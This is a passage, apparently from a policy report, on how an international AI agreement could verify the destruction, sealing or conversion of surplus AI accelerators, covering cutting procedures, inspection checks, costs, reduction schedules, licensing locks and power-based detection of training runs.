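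There is less evidence that anyone can reuse a single memory stack from a finished accelerator. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki, *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*, claims that Chinese companies recover memory by desoldering it, but from packages designed for easy removal. Destroying the stacks would still be prudent, because only three firms could supply new ones.

The Tom's Hardware report on repairs also says that workshops cannot fix a cracked die or an interposer whose layers have separated. The report is a journalist's overview, not a laboratory test, but it suggests that a destruction procedure should target the die and the interposer.

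A chip with minor damage might still work. Nvidia's H100 server module uses only 16,896 of the 18,432 basic arithmetic units on a full die, leaving about 8 percent unused. Repairers have also found ways to switch off faulty memory channels and sell 24-gigabyte RTX 3090 cards as working 20-gigabyte ones. A hole drilled through a die would very probably ruin the whole chip, because it would cut wiring and crack the silicon. A careful rule would still require a cut across the entire die and damage to every memory stack, so that no part of the chip could work on its own.

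### Why data-destruction standards do not fit

Governments and companies already destroy large numbers of memory chips and drives to protect the data on them. The US National Security Agency's current *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) allows owners to destroy solid-state devices in two ways, by grinding them up in an approved machine or by burning them at more than 500°C.

A third option, for memory that loses its contents without power, is to unplug it. Under the manual, the data counts as gone within 60 minutes. An accelerator's stacked memory and built-in cache are both of this kind, so an owner could satisfy the data rules for them by switching the server off for an hour, and the accelerator would still work when switched back on.

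*Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. That test makes sense for a drive that holds secrets, but inspectors under a chip agreement would need to know whether the processor can still calculate.

The data standards can also require more damage than is needed to stop a chip calculating. An earlier edition of NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) required particles of about 2 millimetres, because even a small fragment of memory may hold readable data. Meeting that standard would mean breaking an H100 die into roughly 200 pieces, although breaking it in two is enough to stop it calculating.

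The NSA tells its staff to remove labels before destroying a device and recommends mixing the debris. These steps protect secrets, but they would prevent a treaty inspector from matching the remains to a declared chip.

The unplugging rule could still be useful, because companies will worry about inspectors handling chips that have run confidential models. An hour without power would clear the accelerator's working memory, and the owner could remove the server's drives before inspectors arrived. The NSA also publishes lists of machines it has evaluated. An inspection agency could do the same for chip-cutting equipment, so owners would know in advance which machines would produce acceptable damage.

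US rules for scrapping military equipment have a more suitable aim. The Defense Demilitarization Program Office's *Defense Demilitarization Procedural Guidance* (2022) requires destruction that will "preclude restoration for further use", and it often specifies a measurable result. Workers who crush a mortar tube, for instance, must flatten it until its inner walls touch for 8 inches. But the rules are also meant to stop anyone from identifying related parts in the scrap, so a treaty would have to change that aim too.

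### Five methods compared

No recycler or equipment maker is known to have published the cost or speed of destroying accelerators. The comparison below therefore relies on judgement about how each method works:

| Method | What an inspector could see | Could the owner reverse it? | Likely cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shredding | Fragments, probably without serial numbers | No, if the pieces are much smaller than the die | Fast, but needs a heavy machine and constant observation |
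| Crushing | A broken package, perhaps with one or more memory stacks hidden and intact | Not if the die and every stack crack | Fast and cheap |
| Drilling or cutting | Measurable holes and slots beside a readable serial number | Not if the cuts cross the die and reach every stack | Cheap tools, a few minutes per chip |
| Heating | A burnt board, but perhaps a die that looks undamaged | Uncertain without tests | Slow to heat, but a furnace could take many chips at once |
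| Electronic disabling | Nothing | Possibly, depending on the design | Seconds, if the chip has the feature |

Moderate heat would not destroy a chip and would make it easier to salvage. The solder under a package melts at a little over 200°C, and melting it is the first step of a salvage operation. The NSA's 500°C limit is for destroying data, and nobody is known to have established the temperature at which an accelerator permanently stops working.

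Electronic disabling is attractive because it is fast. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes two designs that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, has studied. With offline licensing, a chip runs only if it has a valid licence. With a "fixed set", a chip can connect only to a limited group of others, which prevents owners from building large clusters. Both designs control how people use working chips, so they would be better suited to chips an owner may keep.

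A manufacturer could in principle build in fuses that permanently disable a chip when they burn out. The inspector would have to trust the design and test the chip to confirm that it no longer worked. Ordinary software locks might be bypassed, since the technician who rebuilt the RTX 4090 used leaked, modified firmware, the low-level software that starts the card.

Cutting seems the best general method because it leaves a measurable result and a readable serial number. Shredding could be an alternative for large batches, on the terms the CFE parties set in 1993 for Germany's cutting machine, with inspectors present whenever the shredder runs. A press might replace the saw if the press's maker could show that it reliably cracks every memory stack.

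### What to check before the cut

A cut-up accelerator is good evidence of a reduction only if it was real. Each fake counted as a destroyed chip lets the owner secretly keep a real one. An inspector therefore has to confirm that each accelerator is on the declared list, genuine, complete and working before anyone damages it.

A label is weak proof of identity, because people can move labels and boards from one chip to another. Chinese factories that rebuild gaming cards sell the stripped boards and coolers second-hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. Inspectors would do better to use their own software to read an identifier stored inside the chip and compare it with the declared serial number. The identifier would have to be unique to each chip, not to each model.

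Inspectors would also need a record that connects that number to the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a chain of custody in which firms document every transfer and storage of chip components. For chips sold before such a system existed, inspectors would have to rely on manufacturers' sales records and the owner's first declaration.

Inspectors could answer most of the other questions with one function test. They would start the server, fill all 80 gigabytes of each H100's memory and run a calculation whose answer they already know. Neither a dummy package nor a chip with missing memory could do this at an H100's speed.

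Some real chips would fail the test because they are broken. PUKmedia's *China Sees Boom in Nvidia AI Chip Repair Business* reports that Nvidia chips typically need repair after two to five years, depending on use. Even if only 2 percent of 100,000 accelerators were broken at any moment, 2,000 would fail.

A country should get credit for destroying dead chips that it included in its declaration. Suppose an agreement allows a country 3 million accelerators and the country declares 5 million, including 100,000 dead ones. If it destroys the dead ones and 1.9 million others, it keeps the 3 million working accelerators it is allowed. Credit for dead chips is a problem only if the owner did not declare them, for instance because it bought them as scrap after the declaration. The CFE Treaty closed the same loophole for weapons.

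A dead chip may not be able to report its identifier, so inspectors need another way to examine it. X-rays could show whether a package contains a die and the right number of memory stacks. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes an analysis that used X-rays, cross-sections and electron microscopy on a memory stack from a newer Nvidia accelerator. This is far too slow to do for every chip, but inspectors could open a random sample of the dead ones with no loss to the owner, since those chips are due for destruction anyway. A limit on how many untestable chips can be credited, like the one the CFE parties set for wrecks in 1995, would reduce the remaining risk.

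### A model procedure for an eight-accelerator server

A procedure in the style of the CFE protocol might read as follows. The measurements are illustrative and would need testing.

1. The owner shall present the server at a reduction site with all eight accelerator modules installed and the server able to start. The owner may remove the storage drives beforehand.
2. The inspectors shall compare the serial numbers of the server and its modules with the notified list.
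3. The inspectors shall start the server with their own software, read the identifier in each accelerator, and run a calculation with a known answer that uses its full memory. They shall set aside any accelerator that fails for separate examination.
4. The workers shall disconnect the server from power for at least 60 minutes, remove the modules and take off their heat sinks. The inspectors shall attach a numbered seal to each module.
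5. Using any tool, the workers shall cut a slot at least 2 millimetres wide through each logic die, from one edge to the opposite edge, and through the interposer beneath it.
6. The workers shall make a hole at least 5 millimetres wide through every memory stack. They shall leave the serial number and the seal readable.
7. The inspectors shall check each slot and hole with a gauge and photograph it beside the serial number.
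8. The owner shall keep the damaged modules until every party has inspected them or given up its right to do so. The owner may then send them for recycling as raw material, but shall not reuse any part of the package.
9. The owner may keep the rest of the server.
10. An accelerator shall leave the count when the inspectors have signed its destruction certificate and the state has notified the other parties.

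The agreement would also need a drawing of each accelerator type, showing where its dies and memory stacks are. A B200, for example, has two logic dies, so workers would have to cut both.

Step 8 would prevent a repeat of the Trenčín case, in which the Slovaks had scrapped most of the remains before NATO's team arrived.

Before adopting the procedure, the inspection agency could cut up a few hundred accelerators and offer repair firms a large reward for making any of them work again. If a firm succeeded, the agency could change the cuts. The test would cost little compared with the value of the chips in a real reduction programme, and it would provide much better evidence than an engineer's opinion.

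### What 100,000 accelerators would take

An owner with 100,000 surplus H100s, installed eight to a server, would have 12,500 servers to process. Those chips would be about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, count worldwide.

An estimate needs assumptions about the work at each site:

- Checking a server takes two hours at a test bench, and each site has ten benches.
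- Cutting and measuring an accelerator takes three minutes, and each site has two cutting stations.
- Work continues for eight hours a day.
- Thirty workers cost $500 a day each, and ten inspectors cost $1,500 a day each, including travel.
- Equipment costs $1 million per site, and transport costs $500 per server.

Ten benches could then check 40 servers, or 320 accelerators, a day, and the two stations could cut the same number. The whole job would take one site 313 working days, or about 15 months. Four sites would need 79 working days, or about 16 weeks.

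| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and inspectors | 313 site-days × $30,000 | $9.4 million |
| Equipment | 4 sites × $1 million | $4.0 million |
| Transport | 12,500 servers × $500 | $6.3 million |
| Total cost of the work | | About $20 million |
| Value of the accelerators | 100,000 × $31,000 | $3.1 billion |
| Value of recovered server parts | 12,500 × $10,000 | $125 million |

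The work would cost about $200 per accelerator, compared with the $8,800 per weapon that Belarus estimated for its CFE reductions. If every task took three times as long, the total would rise to about $38 million, still little more than 1 percent of the chips' value.

With $3.1 billion of hardware at stake, it makes sense to test every server. Testing a random sample could reduce the work, but it would save little money and increase the risk of missing a small number of fakes. If 1 percent of the servers contained only fake accelerators, inspectors who tested 300 servers at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if an owner had 13 fake servers, which would let it keep 104 real accelerators for a hidden cluster, inspectors would need to test about 2,600 servers for the same chance.

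The value of the chips is the least certain large figure in the estimate. It is based on the 2025 price of an H100, because there is no known reliable resale price for 2026. At half that price, the owner would lose $1.55 billion. The $10,000 for recovered parts in each server is also an assumption, but even $2,500 per server would pay for the whole operation.

Letting owners salvage the memory stacks would recover little of the accelerators' value. If the accelerators were B200s, their memory would have cost about $290 million to make, while the accelerators themselves would have sold for around $3.2 billion at the profit margin Epoch AI estimates. Used stacks would be worth less, and some might not survive removal. Salvage would also put a scarce component of new accelerators back into circulation.

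The owner's loss also overstates the cost of making the same hardware again. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000-$40,000* estimated that an H100 costs around $3,100 to manufacture, so making replacements for all 100,000 would cost about $310 million. A country that could still order new accelerators might therefore undo the reduction for far less than the owners had lost, unless the agreement also limited production and sales.

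## How long should a chip reduction period be?

Four sites could probably destroy 100,000 accelerators in about 16 weeks, so the work requires far less time than the CFE Treaty's 40 months. A long period would also be riskier for chips than it was for tanks, because buyers add more chips every quarter and a surplus chip can do prohibited work until it is destroyed.

### Growth during the period

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were probably running, because new chips take roughly three months to install.

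In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every 7 months. More recent figures show slightly slower growth. Epoch AI now finds that the capacity sold each quarter has doubled about every 9 months since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year, which also implies a doubling time of just under 9 months.

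If nothing limits purchases, the stock grows over 40 months by this factor, where d is the doubling time in months:

growth factor = 2^(40/d)

| Assumption | Growth over 40 months | Stock after 40 months, starting from 20 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Stock doubles every 7 months | 52-fold | About 1 billion |
| Stock doubles every 9 months | 22-fold | About 435 million |
| Sales stay at the 2025 level | 3.2-fold | About 64 million |

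The top two rows extrapolate a trend and may well be too high. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts it can keep growing at this pace unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. But even if buyers added only as much each year as in 2025, the stock would more than triple.

Suppose a chip agreement, like the CFE Treaty, applied its ceilings only from month 40. A country with 5 million H100-equivalents and a ceiling of 3 million would have 40 months to destroy 2 million. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped that much capacity in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the country also kept buying chips fast enough to double its stock every 9 months, it would have about 109 million by the deadline. It would then have to scrap nearly all of them at once, and its government would be much more likely to abandon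 the ceiling.

A chip agreement would therefore need to limit new supply from the first day. One simple rule would let an owner take delivery of a new chip only after inspectors had certified the destruction of at least as much capacity. The rule would have to cover chips in warehouses and in transit as well as those in use. At the end of 2025, the gap between chips sold and chips running was about 4 million H100-equivalents, twice the surplus in this example.

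### What the surplus could compute while it waits

Delaying the destruction of surplus chips creates a risk that destroying them later does not remove, because the owner can use them to train AI models in the meantime and keep the models. A tank awaiting destruction does harm only if a war breaks out, and the danger ends once workers have cut it up.

A party that cut only at the CFE Treaty's three deadlines would keep its full surplus for 16 months, 75 percent of it for the next 12 months and 40 percent for the last 12. Together, this is equivalent to keeping the full surplus for:

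16 + 0.75 × 12 + 0.40 × 12 = 29.8 months

Suppose the surplus is 100,000 H100s. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, according to the definition in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Real training runs achieve less than the maximum, so assume 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 40 percent. Over 29.8 months, which is 7.8 × 10^7 seconds, the surplus could perform:

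100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^7) ≈ 3 × 10^27 operations

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The surplus could do about six runs of that size before its owner had to destroy the last chip. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1's training run took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The surplus could instead do nearly 800 runs of that size, or about 3,000 runs at the limit in their draft.

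Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and leading developers have probably trained larger models since. Epoch AI reports that training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If that trend continued, a leading run in late 2026 would need about 4 × 10^27 operations, slightly more than the 100,000 surplus chips could perform in the whole reduction period. The chips would still be a serious resource, since they roughly equal OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 103,000 H100-equivalents.

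How much the length of the reduction period matters depends on whether the agreement monitors the chips a country may keep. If a country keeps 3 million H100-equivalents and nobody checks how it uses them, having another 100,000 for a few years makes little difference. But if inspectors monitor the permitted chips and not the surplus, because it is due for destruction, the surplus becomes the obvious choice for prohibited training.

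### Shorter phases, seals and the newest chips

There are three ways to reduce this risk: shortening the phases, switching the surplus off under seal at the start, and destroying the newest chips first. The table applies the same assumptions to several schedules for 100,000 H100s:

| Schedule | Equivalent time with the full surplus running | Operations | Runs the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
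| CFE deadlines over 40 months | 29.8 months | 3.1 × 10^27 | 6.3 |
| Steady destruction over 40 months | 20 months | 2.1 × 10^27 | 4.2 |
| CFE percentages compressed into 10 months | 7.5 months | 7.8 × 10^26 | 1.6 |
| Steady destruction over 16 weeks | 8 weeks | 1.9 × 10^26 | 0.4 |
| All chips off under seal by day 40 | 40 days | 1.4 × 10^26 | 0.3 |
| All chips off under seal by day 10 | 10 days | 3.5 × 10^25 | 0.07 |

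Shorter phases help a great deal, but how short they can be depends on how fast sites can work. Eliminating a surplus of 2 million H100s in 16 weeks would take 80 sites and about 800 inspectors. Even then, the chips still awaiting elimination could do far more training than the draft agreement would allow.

Sealing would take surplus chips out of use before they are destroyed. Inspectors could open the circuit breakers that feed the surplus servers, lock them with numbered seals, disconnect the network cables and then monitor the electricity meter. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI, so a site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts at full load. An owner who secretly restarted 1,000 of them would add about 1.4 megawatts. Inspectors would notice that in a building that should be drawing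 almost no power, but they could easily miss it if permitted chips were running on the same supply. The surplus should therefore have its own building, or at least its own metered circuits.

A seal's main weakness is that its owner can break it. Since 100,000 H100s could reach the draft's training limit within hours, an alarm might come too late. Inspectors could gain more time by having workers remove the accelerator modules and lock them up away from the servers. The Soviet Union offered a similar safeguard in 1991, when it promised to store its tanks and artillery separately. Reinstalling thousands of modules would probably take weeks. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that new hardware took about three months to install, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI.

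Sealing would also cost owners almost as much as destruction. Figures in Fortune (2026) put the annual profit from an H100 in its second year at $36,000. That is probably too high, since it equals more than $4 for every hour of the year. At that rate, sealing 100,000 chips would cost their owners $3.6 billion a year, though they could limit the loss by sealing the chips that do their least valuable work. Unlike owners of destroyed chips, they could still switch the chips back on if the agreement collapsed. This might make the agreement easier to accept, but it also gives the other parties a reason to want the destruction finished soon.

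If the surplus contains several kinds of chip, destroying the newest first would remove capacity faster, because each one has more capacity. The order would not matter if the surplus were all H100s. In Epoch AI's sales data, one H100 equals about 3.2 of Nvidia's older A100s. Removing 100,000 H100-equivalents would mean destroying about 317,000 A100s but only about 43,000 TPUv7s. If each chip takes the same time to check and cut, starting with TPUv7s would remove capacity about seven times as fast as starting with A100s.

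The CFE Treaty let states scrap their oldest tanks. Chip owners would have less room to do this because so much of the stock is new. If a country's stock had tripled in a year, as the world's did in 2025, chips more than a year old would make up only a third of its capacity. A country that had to cut its stock from 5 million to 3 million could destroy all of these older chips and still fall short.

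Owners would object to losing the newest chips first, since these chips will earn money for the longest. But the newest chips cost less to buy for the same amount of computing performance. In late 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought about 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 or H200, according to Epoch AI.

Of the three remedies, sealing chips reduces the computing done during the period by far the most. If inspectors seal all the chips within days, the order of destruction matters mainly if the agreement fails halfway. Destroying the newest chips first would mean that only older ones could be restarted.

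### Ten days for the largest sites

Notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describe a staged alternative to the 120-day deadline in Scher and colleagues' draft. Countries would have 10 days to declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and bring them under monitoring. They would then have another 30 days to do the same for those with more than 10,000, and smaller data centres would follow in later stages.

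The drafters think governments could locate large data centres in days or weeks, but gathering the chips might take longer because some monitored facilities would need more space. A staged process would give intelligence services time to get better at finding smaller sites. The notes cite as a precedent the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

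But the drafters worry that stages would give countries more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres. An owner with 12,000 chips at one site, for example, would have 40 days to move half of them elsewhere and get below the second threshold. Owners of the smallest sites, which are already the hardest to find, would have the longest warning.

Past smuggling suggests this is a realistic concern. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. The smugglers had years rather than 40 days, but they also had to get the chips across borders.

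The first stage might also cover less than it seems to. The data centres that Epoch AI tracks, which include most of the largest known ones, held 5.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, or about 26 percent of the world total. Some of these sites have fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Unless outside researchers have missed many large sites, most of the world's capacity would still be undeclared after 10 days.

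Staging the declarations by owner would probably work better. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity probably have inventories of their chips, so their governments could require them to declare every site by day 10. Smaller owners could have longer to file, but a ban on moving chips should apply to everyone from the first day. Similarly, the CFE states declared all their weapons at signature and staged only the reductions.

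Even a complete and accurate declaration would not stop owners from using their surplus chips. The surplus of 100,000 H100s could do about 35 training runs at the draft's limit in those 10 days. Owners should therefore have to switch off surplus chips when the agreement takes effect, and inspectors could add the seals as they arrive.

### Does ageing make delay cheap?

Some evidence supports a slower schedule. If AI chips lose most of their value within a few years, governments could save much of the compensation by waiting. According to Fortune, the economic life of AI hardware is about three years, and by its fourth year an H100 loses more than $4,400 a year.

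Chips also fail on their own. The Compute Law Blog, citing Tom's Hardware, reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s for 54 days and recorded 148 failures of the processors and 72 of their memory, a rate of about 9 percent a year. If every failure were permanent, about 27 percent of a surplus would fail over 40 months at that rate.

Chip failures would do little to limit how much computing an owner could do during the reduction period. Many of the failures only interrupted the run, and repair shops can fix some of the rest. An owner could also hand in the broken chips first at each CFE deadline and keep the working ones. In that case, a 9 percent failure rate would reduce the total computing during the period by only about 5 percent.

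Many chips also last much longer than three years. According to the blogger Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia first made in 2020. Google has said that some of its eight-year-old TPUs are still in full use. *On GPU Depreciation*, by ornncompute, reports that Microsoft announced the retirement of several older kinds of Nvidia machine seven to nine years after the chips came out. This evidence comes from the companies themselves and gives little information about how many individual chips failed, but it shows that age alone does not stop a chip from working.

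More importantly, chips become obsolete mostly because better ones replace them. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, explains that a chip's value approaches zero once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. New chips make this happen sooner by doing the same work more cheaply. Limiting new supply would slow this process and keep old chips valuable for longer. Prices already respond to shortages. Rental prices seemed weak in late 2025, according to Princeton CITP, but Epoch AI reports that by May 2026 they had risen about 30 percent that year as supply tightened. The argument for waiting therefore depends on a continuing supply of new chips, which the reduction period would have to stop.

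A government that wanted to break the agreement could run old chips even at a loss. Running 100,000 old H100s at full load would use about 1.2 million megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $100 million at an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour. Many governments could afford that for a secret project. The chips would perform as many operations as when they were new, and better training methods would let the owner do more with them each year.

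The ageing of chips is a better reason to destroy them slowly once they are switched off and sealed. Sealed chips cannot be used for training, so the parties could give the sites enough time to check every server properly. At the assumed rate of work, 25 sites could destroy 2 million H100s in about a year. Allowing much longer would save governments little if they had to compensate owners for earnings lost while the chips were sealed. The parties would also have to keep guarding chips that could be back in use within weeks.

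## Could surplus chips be converted to permitted uses?

The CFE Treaty let a state turn a tank into a bulldozer by removing its gun and part of its armour while keeping its engine and tracks. This was possible because the parts that make a tank a weapon are separate from the parts a bulldozer needs. An AI chip has no separate dangerous part to remove, because the same circuits can run an existing model for customers or train a new one.

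An owner could limit a surplus chip by changing its hardware, restricting it through firmware or a licence, or leaving it intact and changing where it is or who uses it. The table gives five versions of these three approaches. Its judgements about reversal are estimates, because nobody appears to have tested any of the five as a treaty measure.

| Conversion | What an inspector could see | How the owner could undo it | Could it work on existing chips? |
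|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the chip's fast links to other chips | Cuts on the board, and a failed link test | Mount the chip on a new board | Probably, but untested |
| Keep chips in small groups with slow outside connections | Cables, switches and camera footage | Reconnect the cables, within hours or days | Yes |
| Require a licence for the chip to run | Licence records and a function test, but no visible change | Obtain a new licence or tamper with the lock | Only with suitable security features |
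| Run approved models only | Records of the work, which inspectors can check by repeating some of it | Load another model, within minutes | Yes, with new monitoring equipment |
| Reassign the chip to science or public services | Its serial number, location and declared work | Change the software, within minutes | Yes |

### Cutting the links between chips

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, but they can run a finished model on far fewer. Cutting the fast links between chips would therefore be the closest equivalent to removing a tank's gun.

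An isolated chip would be almost useless for training a large model. Based on Scher and colleagues' figures, a single H100 would need about 32 years to reach the training limit in their draft agreement. It could still run a small model, since its 80 gigabytes of memory could hold up to 80 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) at one byte each. But a larger model such as DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need at least nine H100s, so isolating every chip would also prevent many permitted uses.

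Workers could cut the links on the circuit board, where an inspector could confirm by measurement that they no longer worked. A repair workshop could still move the chip package to an undamaged board, but doing this for a large surplus would take time. One Shenzhen repair firm repairs 500 chips a month. At that rate, a dozen firms would need about 17 months to restore 100,000 chips. A government could build a bigger workshop, but other countries would probably still have months to notice.

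A permanent change inside the package would be harder to reverse. Manufacturers could design future chips with fuses that disable only the links, but there is no established way to disable the links on a finished chip and leave the rest working.

### Keeping chips in small groups

A less drastic approach would keep the fast links within a small group of chips, or pod, and slow the connections to everything outside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a pod of 128 chips as an example. Owners could do this with ordinary networking equipment, and inspectors could check it with visits and cameras without seeing confidential code. The report suggests this may be one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon.

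A pod of 128 H100s could reach the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in about three months, so it would still be too large. Eight H100s, the number in a standard server, would need about four years. Pods would therefore have to be very small unless inspectors also checked what each one was doing. Slow connections could also hamper permitted work with images and video, which involve much more data than text.

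Newer training methods weaken bandwidth limits because they need much less communication between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) calculated that, for a 5-billion-parameter model split between two data centres, an ordinary method would need 183 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 90 percent of the time. The new method would need 3 gigabits per second, or 0.75 with compressed data. Larger models would need more, but a limit that would have stopped training a few years ago may no longer do so. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into such methods for this reason.

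*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible controls on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. It rates limits on the network around the chips as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. It rates limits built into the chips as speculative, partly because nobody has established what bandwidth would prevent advanced training while allowing other legitimate work.

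### What Nvidia's chips for China showed

Nvidia has already sold chips with deliberately reduced performance. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chips that combined fast arithmetic with links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. The H800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100, but it did AI arithmetic nearly as fast as the H100.

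The slower links did not prevent large training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Scher and colleagues estimate that the run used about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times their proposed limit. In October 2023 the US government stopped using link speed as a criterion and restricted both chips.

Nvidia then made the H20, which has fast links and memory but only about 15 percent of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic performance. It is much better suited to running models than to training them. Training on H20s is still possible, though slower and more expensive, because seven of them can do roughly as much arithmetic as one H100.

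A fixed specification can also look weak simply because newer chips are faster. The H200, which the US government later allowed Nvidia to sell to China, was a standard product, not a reduced version. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, it was two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips by November 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions of sale, including independent testing and a cap of half the quantity shipped to US customers, but none of those listed limited the size of the models buyers could train.

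Despite these sales, Chinese developers may have needed better chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If so, the weaker permitted chips were limiting enough to make the banned ones worth obtaining, and a strong Chinese model is poor evidence of what the permitted chips can do.

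Export chips such as Nvidia's H20 are only a partial guide to conversion, because Nvidia set their limits before selling them. But comparing converted chips with them would be a useful way to count conversions. If an owner permanently reduced an H100's arithmetic speed to the H20's level, the country could receive credit for eliminating 0.85 H100-equivalents, and the remaining 0.15 would stay in its total. A CFE state, by contrast, received full credit for each tank it converted. The count would also need to include memory, because a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory can still do a large share of some training work.

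### Licences and other locks

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licences, each of which unlocks a set amount of computing. Once that amount is used up, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence. In one version that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip runs at 1 percent of its normal performance.

Licensing a converted chip for a set number of operations would limit how much work it did, but not what kind. A licence for a million operations could be used to train a model or to run one. Restricting the kind of work would require another mechanism to examine it.

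*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that a firmware update could add licensing within a year to existing chips that have three fairly common security features. The paper acknowledged that someone with expensive equipment might bypass the licensing, but said this could be hard to do reliably on thousands of chips.

That may be enough to deter a smuggler, but a treaty has to withstand a government that owns the chips and can spend billions of dollars. Ansari points out that the H100's security features were designed for customers sharing cloud machines and do not protect against physical attack.

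A stronger design would put a separate secure processor beside the AI chip and enclose both in a tamper-proof case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. The online notes for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also allow one to two years for retrofitting, if governments already know where the chips are.

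Building the controls into new chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. As of April 2026, Ansari rated hardware off-switches as still requiring research, meaning they had no working prototype. Governments that had to deal with a surplus immediately would need another solution.

An inspector could test whether a chip stopped working when its licence expired. But the body that issued licences could restore the chip at once, so other countries would have little reason to treat it as eliminated. Many governments would also object to letting a foreign authority switch off their chips.

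### Running a model is part of training it

Most conversion proposals assume that a chip could run existing models without helping to train new ones. Reinforcement learning makes this hard to ensure. In this kind of training, the developer runs a model on many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The adjusted model then makes the next set of attempts.

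In reinforcement learning, running the model to produce attempts can take most of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of roughly 70, 85 and over 90 percent of the time for each training step. The paper's own tests gave lower figures, 49 and 58 percent, partly because the model wrote shorter answers. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 81 and 87 percent for two sizes of model in its more expensive reinforcement stage.

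Suppose an owner uses 100,000 identical chips for reinforcement learning, and 85 percent of the work is running the model. If the owner runs and updates the model on separate machines, about 85,000 of the chips only run it. A rule that let converted chips run models but not train them could still allow those 85,000 chips to contribute to reinforcement learning.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project in which contributors' scattered machines ran the model and supplied most of the computing, while other machines adjusted it. The contributors could use consumer-grade chips and did not need fast links between their machines. Cutting links between chips or keeping them in small pods would therefore do little to prevent this kind of contribution.

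Scher and colleagues' draft counts reinforcement learning as training and would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. But its definition of a training run leaves unclear whether the limit includes operations used to generate the model's attempts on other machines. The final text should explicitly include them, because otherwise an owner could leave most of the operations out of the total.

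Inspectors would then still have to detect AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes using a power meter outside the operator's control. In large training runs, chips typically alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which produces a regular pattern in the site's electricity use. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Over a full day, it detected at least 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise. In small-scale tests, that disguise roughly doubled the computing needed, or increased it further.

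These results are encouraging, but the method has not yet been tested on measurements from a real data centre. It also detects training only indirectly, through the regular pattern. A chip that only produced attempts for reinforcement learning would probably look much more like one serving customers. The meter could help detect conventional training in a hall of converted chips, but inspectors would need other evidence to know what happened to the models' answers.

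Current regulation mostly applies to the computing used in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds remain useful as an initial filter but that governments also need rules for running models. A conversion programme would need such rules from the start.

### Approved models only

The most promising way to separate permitted work from reinforcement learning is to approve particular models. Inspectors would keep a digital fingerprint of each approved model and check that the converted chips ran no other models. Reinforcement learning changes a model after each step, so the updated model would no longer match the fingerprint.

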